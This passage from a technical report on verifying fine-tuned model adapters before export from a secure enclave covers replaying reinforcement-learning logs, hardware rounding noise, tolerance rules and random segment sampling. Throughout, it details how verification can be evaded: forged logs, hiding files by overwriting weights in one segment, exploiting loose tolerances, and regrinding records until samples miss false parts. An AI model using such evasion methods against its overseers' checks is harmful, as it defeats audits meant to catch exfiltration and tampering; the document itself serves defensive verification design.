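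In these cases the custodian can replay a sample of segments instead. It then loses the main benefit of re-derivation, because it has no complete copy of its own to release.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples. It produces several answers to each problem, a grader scores them, and the training step makes the better answers more likely. Custodians will probably see adapters trained this way, since Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1.

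Their experiments used a simple objective:

Σₜ (p_learner / p_sampler) × Advₜ

The sum runs over the tokens of an answer. Adv, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average reward for all answers to the same problem. The program that generates answers is usually separate from the one that trains the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio p_learner/p_sampler corrects for this. The record therefore has to include every generated token, its p_sampler and the reward for each answer.

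Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems from one dataset, with 32 answers to each. If the 320,000 answers average 1,000 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on these 320 million tokens takes 7.1 GPU-hours by the formula above. Generating the answers needs only forward passes, but the model produces each answer one token at a time, which uses a GPU much less efficiently. At an assumed 5,000 tokens a second per GPU, generation takes another 17.8 GPU-hours. The actual rate depends heavily on the model and the length of the answers.

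The custodian can avoid most of this by replaying the logged answers. It feeds them to the training program in their original order and checks that they produce the same updates, which costs about $19 in this example. At a few bytes per token, the log is only 2 or 3 gigabytes. The replay shows that training on those answers and rewards produces the adapter, but not that the model wrote the answers. A researcher who could edit the log could insert her own text, and the run she declared as reinforcement learning would then be ordinary training on undeclared data.

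Two checks that take little extra compute make this harder. The replay already computes the probability of every logged token, so the custodian can compare these values with the recorded p_sampler. Text the model didn't generate will tend to contain tokens to which it assigns very low probability. If the grader is a program, such as one that checks solutions to math problems, the custodian can also regrade the answers. Neither check would expose a researcher who generated 1,000 answers to a problem and logged the 32 that suited her, because the model generated all 32. To prevent that, the custodian's software has to record each answer as the model produces it.

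Regenerating the answers from the seed costs about $68 in total and removes the need to trust the log, but a tiny numerical difference can prevent an exact match. If it changes one token, the rest of that answer can change, and then so can the reward and the next update, after which every later answer comes from a slightly different model. An exact match therefore requires generation software that gives identical results every time, including when it processes answers in batches.

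A custodian without such software can still re-run the fine-tune, because it releases its own copy. The new adapter will differ from the researcher's, but it comes from the declared procedure and contains nothing from her log. The custodian won't learn whether her adapter came from the declared run, and she will receive a model she has never tested. When results are as noisy as those of reinforcement learning, the new adapter may be noticeably worse than hers, so the comparison on shared tests is essential.

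Some rewards can't be regenerated, for instance if people graded the answers. The custodian then has to accept the logged grades, which the researcher may have influenced. If the custodian regenerates everything else, the grades give the researcher only limited influence, because a right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit and 320,000 of them carry at most 40 kilobytes. Thinking Machines use the same count to estimate how much a model can learn from such a run. The limit no longer applies if the researcher can also supply the answers.

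For a run of this size, regeneration is worth the extra $50. For a run a hundred times larger, replaying all the logged answers and regenerating a random share of them is a reasonable compromise, as long as the custodian's own software kept the log.

### Running the job only once

If the custodian releases its own copy, it could also be the only party to run the training. The researcher submits her data, code and settings, the custodian runs the job, and its software signs the result. Customers of commercial fine-tuning services already work in roughly this way. Srivastava and colleagues name OpenAI's fine-tuning API and Amazon SageMaker as examples of such services.

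This halves the compute for each export. The custodian also doesn't have to compare files or set a tolerance, because there is only one file. The review of inputs and the limit on seeds stay the same.

Researchers would lose some freedom to experiment. They often watch the loss during training and stop a run that is going badly or lower the learning rate halfway through. In a submitted job, they would have to write such decisions into the code in advance. Queuing for every attempt would also make searching for good settings very slow. The custodian can avoid most of this by letting researchers train freely inside the enclave and requiring a submitted job only for what they want to export. This is re-derivation without the step of comparing the two copies, though the researcher can still test the custodian's copy against her own before it leaves.

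The other drawback is that everyone has to trust the custodian's pipeline. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a company training models for a client might add misleading data, plant a backdoor that responds to certain prompts, or train for fewer steps to save money. A researcher who submits a job faces the same risks. Her custodian may also be the company that built the base model, and her adapter may be meant to demonstrate a flaw in it. A signature shows who ran the job, but not whether they ran it properly. Ordinary mistakes are more likely than sabotage, and some are harder to notice with a single run. If a faulty GPU corrupts the training, there is no second result to compare. Re-derivation wouldn't reveal a bug in the registered image, though, because the bug would affect both runs equally.

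Srivastava and colleagues propose settling such disputes by having an independent auditor repeat the training. Both sides store hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the two below it and the top hash summarises the whole run. If the top hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the two sides work down the tree, at each level following the branch with the earliest disagreement. With a hash for each of the researcher's 3,750 steps, they would find the first disputed step in about 12 comparisons, and a judge would only need to repeat that step to see who is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal a requested hash within the time allowed fails the audit.

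The method depends on honest runs producing identical weights. The auditor would also have to work inside the enclave, because the check requires access to the confidential base model. Hardware attestation could reduce the need for an auditor, but it would require trusting the chip's manufacturer.

For most exports, it is best to let researchers experiment freely in the enclave and then submit one job. The custodian should add the full comparison when the researcher has already based findings on her own copy, or when it has reason to doubt her account of the run. Researchers should also be able to request an independent rerun, particularly if their results could embarrass the custodian.

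## Deciding whether two runs match when hardware adds noise

If the custodian repeats the medical fine-tune and gets a different hash, either the researcher's run was not the one she declared or the two machines rounded some numbers differently. The custodian can't tell which from the hash alone. The best solution is to set up the machines so that they round identically. Where that is impossible, the custodian needs a tolerance for small differences between the runs, and a badly chosen tolerance will let false transcripts pass.

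### Where the differences come from

A computer stores each number in a limited number of binary digits, so it has to round the result of nearly every addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic:

(0.1 + (−0.1)) + 0.2 = 0.200000003

(0.1 + 0.2) + (−0.1) = 0.200000018

These results are neighbouring 32-bit numbers. But a large model adds thousands of products for each number in a layer's output, and every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

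A GPU splits a long sum among many processing units and then combines the partial results. The program that does this for one operation is called a kernel. Several things can change the order in which it adds:

- **GPU type.** Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPUs differ in the number and size of their compute units, so software divides the same sum differently on each.
- **Timing.** In some kernels, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. These "atomic additions" can happen in a different order each time, even on one machine. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, names them as a common cause of training runs that don't repeat.
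- **Choice of kernel.** Some software times several kernels and keeps the fastest, so a small fluctuation in speed can lead it to choose another one.
- **Batch size.** LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how kernels split their sums differently when they process more or fewer requests together.
- **Parallel layout.** Dividing a model or a batch among four GPUs instead of two moves the points at which the sums split. This happens even if the batches stay the same, as they do with the data loader in PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026).

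Some differences arise even when operations run in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues point out that hardware can compute a × b + c with one instruction that rounds once, or with two that round separately, and compilers make different choices on different machines. Apple's GPUs also replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.

The combined effect can be large. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (*CertiSum*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once on an AMD GPU and once on an Nvidia GPU, with identical starting weights and batches. With the vendors' own kernels for 4-bit numbers, the losses differed from the first step onward. The median difference was 0.75 per cent on web text, and the largest was 13 per cent. Training in 4-bit numbers is especially sensitive to such hardware differences. When they split a model across four GPUs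 instead of two, 18 times as many of its predictions changed in 4-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What earlier experiments found

Jia and colleagues measured this noise in 2021 on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection. They made 200 passes through the data in batches of 128, which comes to 78,000 training steps. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights, batches and settings, and measured how far the new weights were from the recorded ones:

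normalized error = d(W, W′) / d_ref

Here W is the recorded set of weights, W′ is the replayed set and d is the ordinary (l2) distance between them. The reference distance d_ref is the distance between two models trained separately on the same data, from different random starts and with different batches. An error near 1 therefore means that the replay ended up about as far from the original as a separately trained model would be.

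| What Jia and colleagues repeated | Normalized l2 error |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, each from the recorded weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 0.569 |

The deterministic operations slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. On a larger classifier, ResNet-50, they didn't reduce the error, probably because they didn't cover that model's main source of noise. Jia and colleagues concluded that a verifier can't reproduce a whole training run and has to replay short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint. They took their measurements with the software of the time, so a custodian shouldn't use those numbers to set a tolerance today.

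By 2024, Srivastava and colleagues had trained a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on three Nvidia GPU architectures. With the same software, seed and deterministic settings, whole runs produced identical weights only when they used the same architecture.

Their remedy is to compute in 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect only the last few digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes them. It doesn't when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. They show the same problem at lower precision by adding 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the numbers in two different orders gives totals about two millionths apart. Rounding to 16 bits turns these totals into 23.390625 and 23.375, which makes the gap thousands of times larger.

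The trainer therefore logs an entry for each value. If the value is near a boundary, the entry records whether the original run rounded up or down, and the auditor's program copies that choice. Otherwise, the entry marks the value for normal rounding. With this log, every pair of GPU types produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

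Storage is the main drawback. Each log entry has three possible values, so five entries fit in one byte (3⁵ = 243). The compressed log still took 18 to 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 for ResNet-50, although the auditor needed at most about 25 of the recorded choices in a typical step. The log grows with the number of tokens in a batch and with the width and depth of the model. Scaling by these factors gives an estimate of roughly 25 terabytes for the researcher's 3,750 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model.

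Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest trainer could also exploit the log by working out which values are near a boundary on the auditor's GPU, trying different rounding choices and keeping the model she prefers. They think this gives her little freedom, because every candidate model still comes from the declared data and settings. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) separately object in *Verde* that nothing guarantees the differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits.

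### Making the weights identical

Arun and colleagues remove the differences at their source by fixing the order of the additions. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum

Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ

Their library, RepOps, lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. When they used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on an Nvidia A100, training took 126 per cent longer than with standard PyTorch. This version works only on a single GPU and only with 32-bit numbers, because hardware follows the shared arithmetic standard less consistently at lower precision.

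Donaghy and colleagues used a later version of RepOps to train their 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 GPUs. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with optimized PyTorch.

Rhyner and colleagues take a different approach, in which the order no longer matters. Their method, CertiSum, works with 4-bit numbers, whose products have very few digits. If aₖ and bₖ are the numbers in a sum, written as whole multiples of a common unit, the hardware can add their products without rounding as long as

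Σₖ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

because a 32-bit floating-point number has room for 24 significant binary digits. Every order then gives the same exact total. On web text, 99.2 per cent of the matrix outputs needed no more than 24 digits. CertiSum uses quick upper bounds to find outputs that are certain to be exact, and computes the others with slower, exact methods. Over 200 steps, the weights and optimizer state matched bit for bit between AMD and Nvidia GPUs. On the AMD machines, they also stayed identical when the number of GPUs and the division of work changed every 40 steps.

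| Method | What can differ between the two runs | Precision tested | Running time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework's deterministic mode | Nothing | 4 to 32 bits | 1.02 times in NVIDIA's Megatron Core |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPU type | 32 bits, computed in 64 | 1.2 to 1.7 times |
| RepOps (Arun and colleagues) | GPU type | 32 bits | 2.26 times for LoRA |
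| RepOps (Donaghy and colleagues) | Almost any hardware | Mainly 8-bit integers | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | GPU maker and number of GPUs | 4 bits | 1.12 to 1.61 times for larger inputs |

The Megatron Core figure comes from a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues, but deterministic mode can slow training more than this. Their own timings on AMD GPUs imply that it slowed 16-bit training by at least 37 per cent in one configuration, which would add about 25 minutes to the medical fine-tune.

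### What works for an adapter now

For most adapters, deterministic mode on matching GPUs is enough. The custodian owns the machines, so it has little reason to accept the overhead of a method that also works on other hardware. Replaying from a checkpoint doesn't add noise by itself. When Rhyner and colleagues stopped and resumed a run several times on a single AMD GPU, the losses matched bit for bit, even with their ordinary 4-bit version, which doesn't use the exact sums.

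Deterministic mode has to be on during both the researcher's original run and the rerun, so the custodian should build it into the registered software image. Fixing the seed is not enough, and AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* lists bitwise determinism as a separate goal. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives example settings for a system that trains with Megatron. They turn on Megatron's deterministic mode, disallow algorithms whose results vary between runs, fix how GPUs combine their results and fix the size of the matrix library's working memory. The user must also uninstall FlashAttention 3, a popular attention kernel.

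LoRA's matrix A can add to this noise. It maps thousands of inputs to only a few outputs (16 at rank 16), so some kernels keep the whole GPU busy by splitting each long sum into pieces and combining them with atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) tested such a kernel while a model was answering requests, and 37 to 40 per cent of the outputs changed between repeats. None changed when the pieces were combined in a fixed order. The test covered text generation, but a training program that uses a similar kernel would have the same problem.

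The custodian should therefore test each software image before relying on it. The custodian can train the same sample adapter for 75 steps on two machines of the same type and compare the hashes of the final checkpoints. Each run takes about 80 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter model. The test should be repeated whenever the driver or GPU type changes.

Batch size also matters when the custodian compares the answers of two adapters. In the LoRA study, about 39 per cent of outputs changed when the batch size changed, even with the deterministic kernel. Two copies of the same adapter could appear to disagree on many questions because one was given them one at a time and the other in batches of 32. Both adapters should get the same questions in the same batches.

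Reinforcement learning also needs repeatable text generation if the custodian wants to regenerate the model's answers rather than rely on the log. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable token and runs on the user's own hardware. The lab released "batch-invariant" kernels, which give each request the same result regardless of what else is in the batch.

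Such kernels used to be slow but have quickly become faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Detent* that the deterministic modes of two widely used text-generation programs take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. If the same ratios applied to the 17.8 GPU-hours of generation in the earlier mathematics example, the older modes would need 30 to 183 GPU-hours and the new system 19 to 21.

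A trainer that uses the same kernels as Detent computes exactly the same token probabilities as the generator. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) achieved this on Google's TPUs in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*. With such a trainer, the custodian can require every recorded probability to match exactly instead of judging which discrepancies look suspicious.

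### The decision rule

If both runs used deterministic mode, the same software, and the same type and number of GPUs, the custodian should require equal hashes at every checkpoint. It should not apply a tolerance if the hashes differ, because the image has already passed a test in which rounding did not vary.

To find the cause, the custodian can replay the first mismatched segment twice from the last matching checkpoint. If the two replays differ, the set-up is not deterministic, and the custodian should fix it and run the training again. If the replays match each other but not the record, random noise in the replay doesn't explain the mismatch. The original GPU may have made an error, the original run may have used a different kernel, or the researcher may have trained on something she didn't declare.

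If the original GPUs have gone out of service, or an outside auditor has a different type, the custodian should replay the run segment by segment, loading the recorded checkpoint at the start of each one. If it compared only the final weights, differences from hardware noise could build up over thousands of steps, as they did for Jia and colleagues. Replaying every segment takes about as much compute as one full rerun.

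For each segment, let W be the recorded weights at the start. The recorded update g is the recorded weights at the end minus W, and the replayed update g′ is the replayed weights at the end minus W. The reproduction error is ‖g − g′‖, the distance between the two updates.

### Why a fixed tolerance is too loose

Jia and colleagues accept a segment if this error is below a fixed number δ, which they set above the largest honest error and below d_ref. This assumes that the noise is equally large throughout training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, criticize the assumption, and they and others have built spoofs that exploit loose tolerances. Their alternative is to accept a segment only if

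‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a fraction that the verifier chooses. The permitted error then shrinks when the update does.

The difference between a fixed and a relative tolerance matters for adapters because many learning-rate schedules end close to zero, so the last segments barely change the weights. Suppose honest replays of early segments have errors of up to 0.02, and the custodian adds a margin and sets a fixed tolerance of 0.05. Under the relative rule, it sets α to 0.05.

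| Segment | Length of update | Error | Fixed limit | Relative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, honest | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 (accept) | 0.10 (accept) |
| Last, honest | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.05 (accept) | 0.0015 (accept) |
| Last, trained on undeclared data | 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.05 (accept) | 0.0015 (reject) |

In the last row, the recorded and replayed updates have the same length but are at right angles, as unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions nearly always are. The distance between them is √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042. The fixed rule accepts this segment even though its recorded update is unrelated to the declared one, while under the relative rule the error is 28 times the limit. Training on similar but undeclared text might produce an update only 60 degrees from the declared one. The error would then be 0.03, which is still 20 times the relative rule's limit.

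g can be drawn as an arrow from the starting weights, with a ball around its tip that contains every replayed result the custodian would accept. If the ball's radius is a fixed fraction of the arrow's length, the range of accepted directions stays the same however short the arrow is, so the replayed update has to point in roughly the same direction as g. If the radius itself is fixed, that range widens as the arrow gets shorter. Once the radius exceeds the arrow's length, the ball surrounds the starting point, and some updates in every direction pass, including the direction opposite to g.

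Fang and colleagues prove that a suitable α exists for any angle the verifier wants to allow. The relation follows from the triangle that g, g′ and the line between their tips form. If the angle between the updates is θ, the relative rule guarantees

θ < 2 arcsin(α/2)

An α of 0.05 allows less than 3 degrees, and an α of 1 allows up to 60. Fang and colleagues found that even α = 1 stopped every attack known at the time. But α = 1 is far too loose for exports, because the error could be almost as large as the update.

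They also show that each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a given share of honest replays. As the tolerance grows, the share accepted rises continuously from zero to one, so at some point it reaches the chosen value. The proof doesn't provide a way to calculate that tolerance, which depends on the hardware and software, and Fang and colleagues leave how to calculate it as an open problem.

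The custodian therefore has to measure the noise on its own machines. It can take honest segments from the beginning, middle and end of several runs, replay them on the other type of GPU, divide each error by the length of the shorter update, and set α somewhat above the largest ratio. The segments should be as long as those in the real transcript, because differences build up over longer segments.

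AdamW makes these measurements especially important. It scales updates so that a parameter with a gradient close to zero can still take a fairly large step, and rounding may determine the direction. Errors in an honest rerun can therefore be much larger than the rounding itself. In a LoRA run, this is most likely in the early steps, because B starts at zero, which makes A's first gradient exactly zero and the next ones tiny.

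Each honest segment must pass at a very high rate. If honest segments pass 99 per cent of the time, independently of one another, an honest run with 50 segments passes only about 61 per cent of the time. To accept 99 per cent of honest runs, the custodian needs a rate of about 99.98 per cent per segment. The custodian should also calculate the ratio separately for each A and B matrix, because a large change in one small matrix can go unnoticed in a total over 42 million parameters.

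### What a tolerance leaves open

Any tolerance accepts more than one file. If it leaves b bits free in each of n parameters, those bits can carry at most

n × b / 8 bytes

of information that the check will not catch. With the 42 million parameters of the researcher's adapter, a single free bit in each amounts to about 5 megabytes. The base model is about 3,000 times as large, so taking out all of it this way would require thousands of exports, but 5 megabytes is plenty for a smaller secret, such as a confidential document.

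The relative rule reduces this capacity but doesn't eliminate it, because the range has to be wide enough to allow for the noise in honest runs. Requiring equal hashes does eliminate it, at least for anything added outside the declared run. When the custodian has to use a tolerance, it should therefore release its own copy. If it has to release the researcher's file, it should estimate how many bits the tolerance left free and keep a running total across all her exports.

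## Replaying only a sample of the run

A custodian can replay a few segments of a fine-tune instead of the whole run. The medical fine-tune has 50 segments of 75 steps, and each takes about 80 seconds to replay. Replaying five takes less than 7 minutes, compared with 67 for the full run. The check misses any false segment outside the sample, so its value depends on how the custodian picks the sample and how many segments in the run are false.

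### Replaying the largest updates

Jia and colleagues pick segments by how far the weights moved. Their verification algorithm works as follows:

1. Check that the first recorded weights are a legitimate starting point.
2. Measure the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints.
3. For each pass through the data, sort the segments by this distance and select the Q largest.
4. For each selected segment, check the hashes of its training examples, load the checkpoint at its start and repeat its k training steps with the recorded batches and hyperparameters.
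5. Compare the result with the next recorded checkpoint, and reject the whole record if the distance exceeds the tolerance.

For a run with E passes through the data, the verifier repeats

E × Q × k

training steps. The medical fine-tune has three passes and a checkpoint every 75 steps, so with Q = 2 the custodian would repeat 450 of the 3,750 steps, which takes about 8 minutes.

The verifier replays the largest updates because honest training tends to move in small steps, while a forger who cuts corners usually has to make a jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues tested this with a forged log made from two genuine ones. They trained a new model from a random start for a while, then switched to a "stolen" model and fine-tuned it for one pass. Every step in the forged log was real except the one where the two logs met. There, the weights moved about the distance between two unrelated models, much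 further than in any honest step. Replaying the single largest step in each pass was enough to find the jump. With 390 steps per pass, replaying one random step per pass would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

Selecting the largest updates works less well when the false segment's updates are of ordinary size. If the researcher trains one segment on undeclared text at the declared learning rate, the weights will probably move about as far as they do in the neighbouring segments. A forger who knows the selection rule can also add genuine but very large updates to use up the Q replays, so Jia and colleagues suggest checking some random updates as well.

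Ranking steps for replay can catch some types of cheating better than others. Xia and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. In each run they altered five steps, either by quadrupling the learning rate or by skipping the update, then ranked all the steps by the change in the loss and the size of the update. Over three runs of each type, the top 15 per cent of the ranking contained 9 of the 15 steps with the wrong learning rate but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. A random 15 per cent would have contained about two of each.

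A random sample needed 74 of the 200 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the five altered steps. A sample that favoured highly ranked steps needed only 19 when the learning rate was wrong, but 92 in two of the three runs with skipped updates. Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers knowing which steps they had altered. A custodian won't know that, so it can't tell in advance whether the ranking will help.

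### Drawing the sample after the record is complete

With a random sample, the custodian doesn't have to guess what a false segment looks like. This works only if the researcher can't predict the sample, so the custodian should draw it after its software has stored the hash of the final checkpoint.

Revealing the sample gradually during training is also unsafe. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to the checkpoints of one pass at a time, and the verifier then announces which ones it will check. They point out that once the verifier has announced its last check, the trainer knows nobody will look at the rest of the run. Jin and colleagues likewise prefer to audit after training, because a provider that watches an audit in progress can learn how often the client checks and which parts it favours.

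The random numbers also have to come from outside the record. Computing the sample from the hashes in the record would let anyone confirm that the verifier didn't choose it unfairly, but it would also let a trainer prepare a false record, compute the resulting sample, and change some irrelevant detail until the sample misses every false part. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured this attack in a scheme for verifying a language model's answers. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If a sample had only a 2.5 per cent chance of missing every false part, the attacker would need about 40 attempts on average, or half a second.

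Lim and Yong therefore require a single accepted record for each request, followed by a random value that the party being checked can't influence. They also warn that retries must not give that party new chances. In the enclave, this means the custodian draws one sample per run with fresh random bits. If the researcher withdraws her export request after the draw, the custodian should still finish the replay. Otherwise she could submit several doctored runs and withdraw each one whose sample looked likely to expose the doctoring.

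The sampled segments also have to belong to the run that produced the exported file. Nguyen and colleagues note that their protocol doesn't yet require this, so a trainer could submit checkpoints from one run and the model from another. Comparing hashes can close this gap by checking that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last segment ends at the submitted model. The custodian's record already links the segments this way, because each checkpoint ends one segment and starts the next, and the custodian already compares the exported file with the last checkpoint.

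### What a random sample detects

Suppose a run has N segments, of which f are false, and the custodian replays s different ones chosen at random. There are C(N, s) possible samples, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from N. Of these, C(N − f, s) contain no false segment. If every replay of a false segment exposes it, the chance of detection is

P = 1 − C(N − f, s) / C(N, s)

Consider the medical fine-tune with 5 of its 50 segments replayed. If 25 are false, the first replay misses them with probability 25/50. That leaves 24 honest segments among 49, so the second misses with probability 24/49, and so on:

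25/50 × 24/49 × 23/48 × 22/47 × 21/46 = 0.025

The custodian therefore detects the fraud 97.5 per cent of the time. If only one segment is false, the same calculation gives

49/50 × 48/49 × 47/48 × 46/47 × 45/46 = 45/50

and the chance of detection is just 10 per cent.

| False segments out of 50 | Detected with 5 replays | Detected with 10 replays | Replays needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.5% | over 99.9% | 5 |
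| 10 | 69% | 92% | 12 |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 22 |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 39 |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 48 |

For a single false segment, the formula reduces to s/N, the share of the run that the custodian replays. To be 95 per cent sure of catching it, the custodian must replay at least 95 per cent of the run. With 50 segments, that means replaying 48, which saves less than 3 minutes compared with replaying them all.

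Experimental results roughly match these calculations. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated part of a run and replayed ten random segments. They used the simpler formula (1 − p)ˢ, where p is the fabricated share, as an upper bound on the chance that the fraud passes. With 10 per cent of the run fabricated, the bound was 35 per cent, and 31 to 49 per cent of the false runs passed, depending on the type of model. With 30 per cent fabricated, 2 to 4 per cent passed, and with half fabricated, none did.

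In one of the runs that passed, the sample did include a partly fabricated segment. The trainer had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the remaining error was below a very loose tolerance. The formula assumes that a sampled fabrication is always caught, so its results are the best case for a custodian that relies on a tolerance.

### Why one false segment is enough

These numbers are useful to someone who suspects a contractor of skipping work. The contractor would save only 2 per cent of the cost by skipping one segment in 50, and would almost certainly be caught if it skipped half. The numbers are less useful against a researcher who wants to smuggle something out, because that does not require falsifying half the run.

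Suppose an attacker manages to run a second program beside the training job, and it hides a file in the adapter by overwriting some of the weights during segment 31. The custodian's software records the altered checkpoint and training continues normally from there, so the other 49 segments all replay correctly. Later steps will disturb the hidden data somewhat, but she can store it with enough redundancy to survive. If five of the 50 segments are replayed at random, she has a 90 per cent chance of getting the file out.

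She could also use the false segment to train on undeclared text. A segment contains 1,200 examples, so it could easily include a few hundred confidential records.

Lim and Yong face the same limit when they check a language model's answers. They divided the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks and produced cryptographic proofs for five of them: the first, the last and three chosen at random. If one of the 161 chunks between the first and last is false, the chance of checking it is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. Making the proof of each chunk stronger doesn't help, because the false chunk usually isn't among those checked. Some cryptographic schemes first encode their data so that one error spreads to many places, where a small sample is likely to find it, but a log of training steps has no such encoding.

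More frequent checkpoints help only if the cheating lasts for a while. Suppose the custodian saves a checkpoint every 15 steps, which divides the run into 250 segments, and replays 25 of them, still a tenth of the run. If the researcher trained on undeclared data for 75 steps, five segments are now false, and the chance of detection rises from 10 to 41 per cent. But overwriting the weights takes only a moment, so it still affects one segment and the chance of catching it stays at 10 per cent.

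Liu and Sharma strengthen sampling by recording a compact projection of the weights at every step. They prove that a change to only a few parameters will show up in this projection, so a cheat has to alter many parameters at once. With this recording, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. The projection makes a false update easier to recognise when someone replays it, but a dense change made in a single step will still be caught only if the random sample includes that step.

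### AFTUNE, a working system for fine-tuning

AFTUNE is the closest working system to what a custodian needs. Jin and colleagues built it for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. The replay runs on the provider's premises in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which reports only whether the check passed.

The TEE used to test AFTUNE had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model and its training state. AFTUNE therefore divides the computation into blocks, each covering a group of consecutive layers over a group of consecutive training steps. A typical block covers four layers for eight steps. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and training on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps, so that run has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

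During training, the provider records what crosses the edges of each block:

- the activations (intermediate results) that enter and leave its group of layers at every step
- the gradients that travel back through the same layers
- the weights and optimizer state at its first and last step

It sends hashes of all this to the customer and keeps the data. To check a block, the TEE loads the recorded inputs and compares them with the hashes. It then repeats the calculations and compares the results with the recorded outputs, allowing for small numerical differences.

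The provider computes the hashes, so the customer can't assume they come from genuine values. But each block's output must be the next block's input, and the chain ends at two things the customer can rely on: a base-model hash that the provider published before the contract, and the customer's own data.

#### What it costs

Recording slowed the training of Qwen3-14B by 11 to 28 per cent. Using larger blocks leaves fewer edges to hash and store, but each block takes longer to check.

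| Block size for Qwen3-14B | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

These runs trained all the weights with plain stochastic gradient descent. AdamW adds more recording overhead because its running averages also need hashing. For Llama 3.1 8B with the middle block size, AdamW raised the overhead from 21 to 33 per cent and the time to check a block from 48 to 83 seconds.

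Jin and colleagues also tested LoRA, using rank-64 adapters on two of the attention matrices. Recording lengthened training by 16 to 17 per cent for the Llama model and 13 to 14 per cent for the Qwen model. Storage stayed high, at about 115 gigabytes per 2,048 examples for Llama and 151 for Qwen, because the activations and gradients are just as large when only a small part of the model is trained. Saving only every eighth adapter checkpoint reduced the Llama total by less than 3 gigabytes.

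Checking one block of the Llama LoRA run took 34 seconds, so checking all 128 in sequence would take 73 minutes, compared with 45 seconds to train without any recording. Several TEEs could share the work, but a customer would still have reason to check only a sample.

#### What it detects

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting several kinds of cheating on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table below, the larger blocks cover four layers and eight steps. The smaller blocks cover four layers and four steps in the rows on poisoned data, and two layers and eight steps in the rows below those.

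| What the provider did | Share of blocks checked | Larger blocks | Smaller blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the steps | 5% | 99.3% | – |
| Skipped a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% | – |
| Poisoned 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% | 59.0% |
| The same, checking only blocks where data enters | 10% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Replaced every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| Replaced 75% of the layers at one step | 20% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
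| Changed 20% of the parameters | 30% | 51.4% | 76.3% |
| Changed 10% of the parameters | 50% | 50.0% | 74.9% |

Skipped training is easy to catch because it affects many blocks. Changing a tenth of the parameters at one step affects only one of the larger blocks, so checking half the blocks catches it half the time.

The apparent exception, checking only blocks where data enters, is partly a result of the short run, in which only 16 of the 128 blocks take in training data. If the 10 per cent refers to all the blocks, the customer is checking about 13 of those 16. A custodian gains nothing from this approach, because each of its replays already covers every layer.

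#### How precise the comparison has to be

AFTUNE compares numbers within a tolerance, so Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make changes small enough to go undetected. The result depended on the number format and on what the attacker changed.

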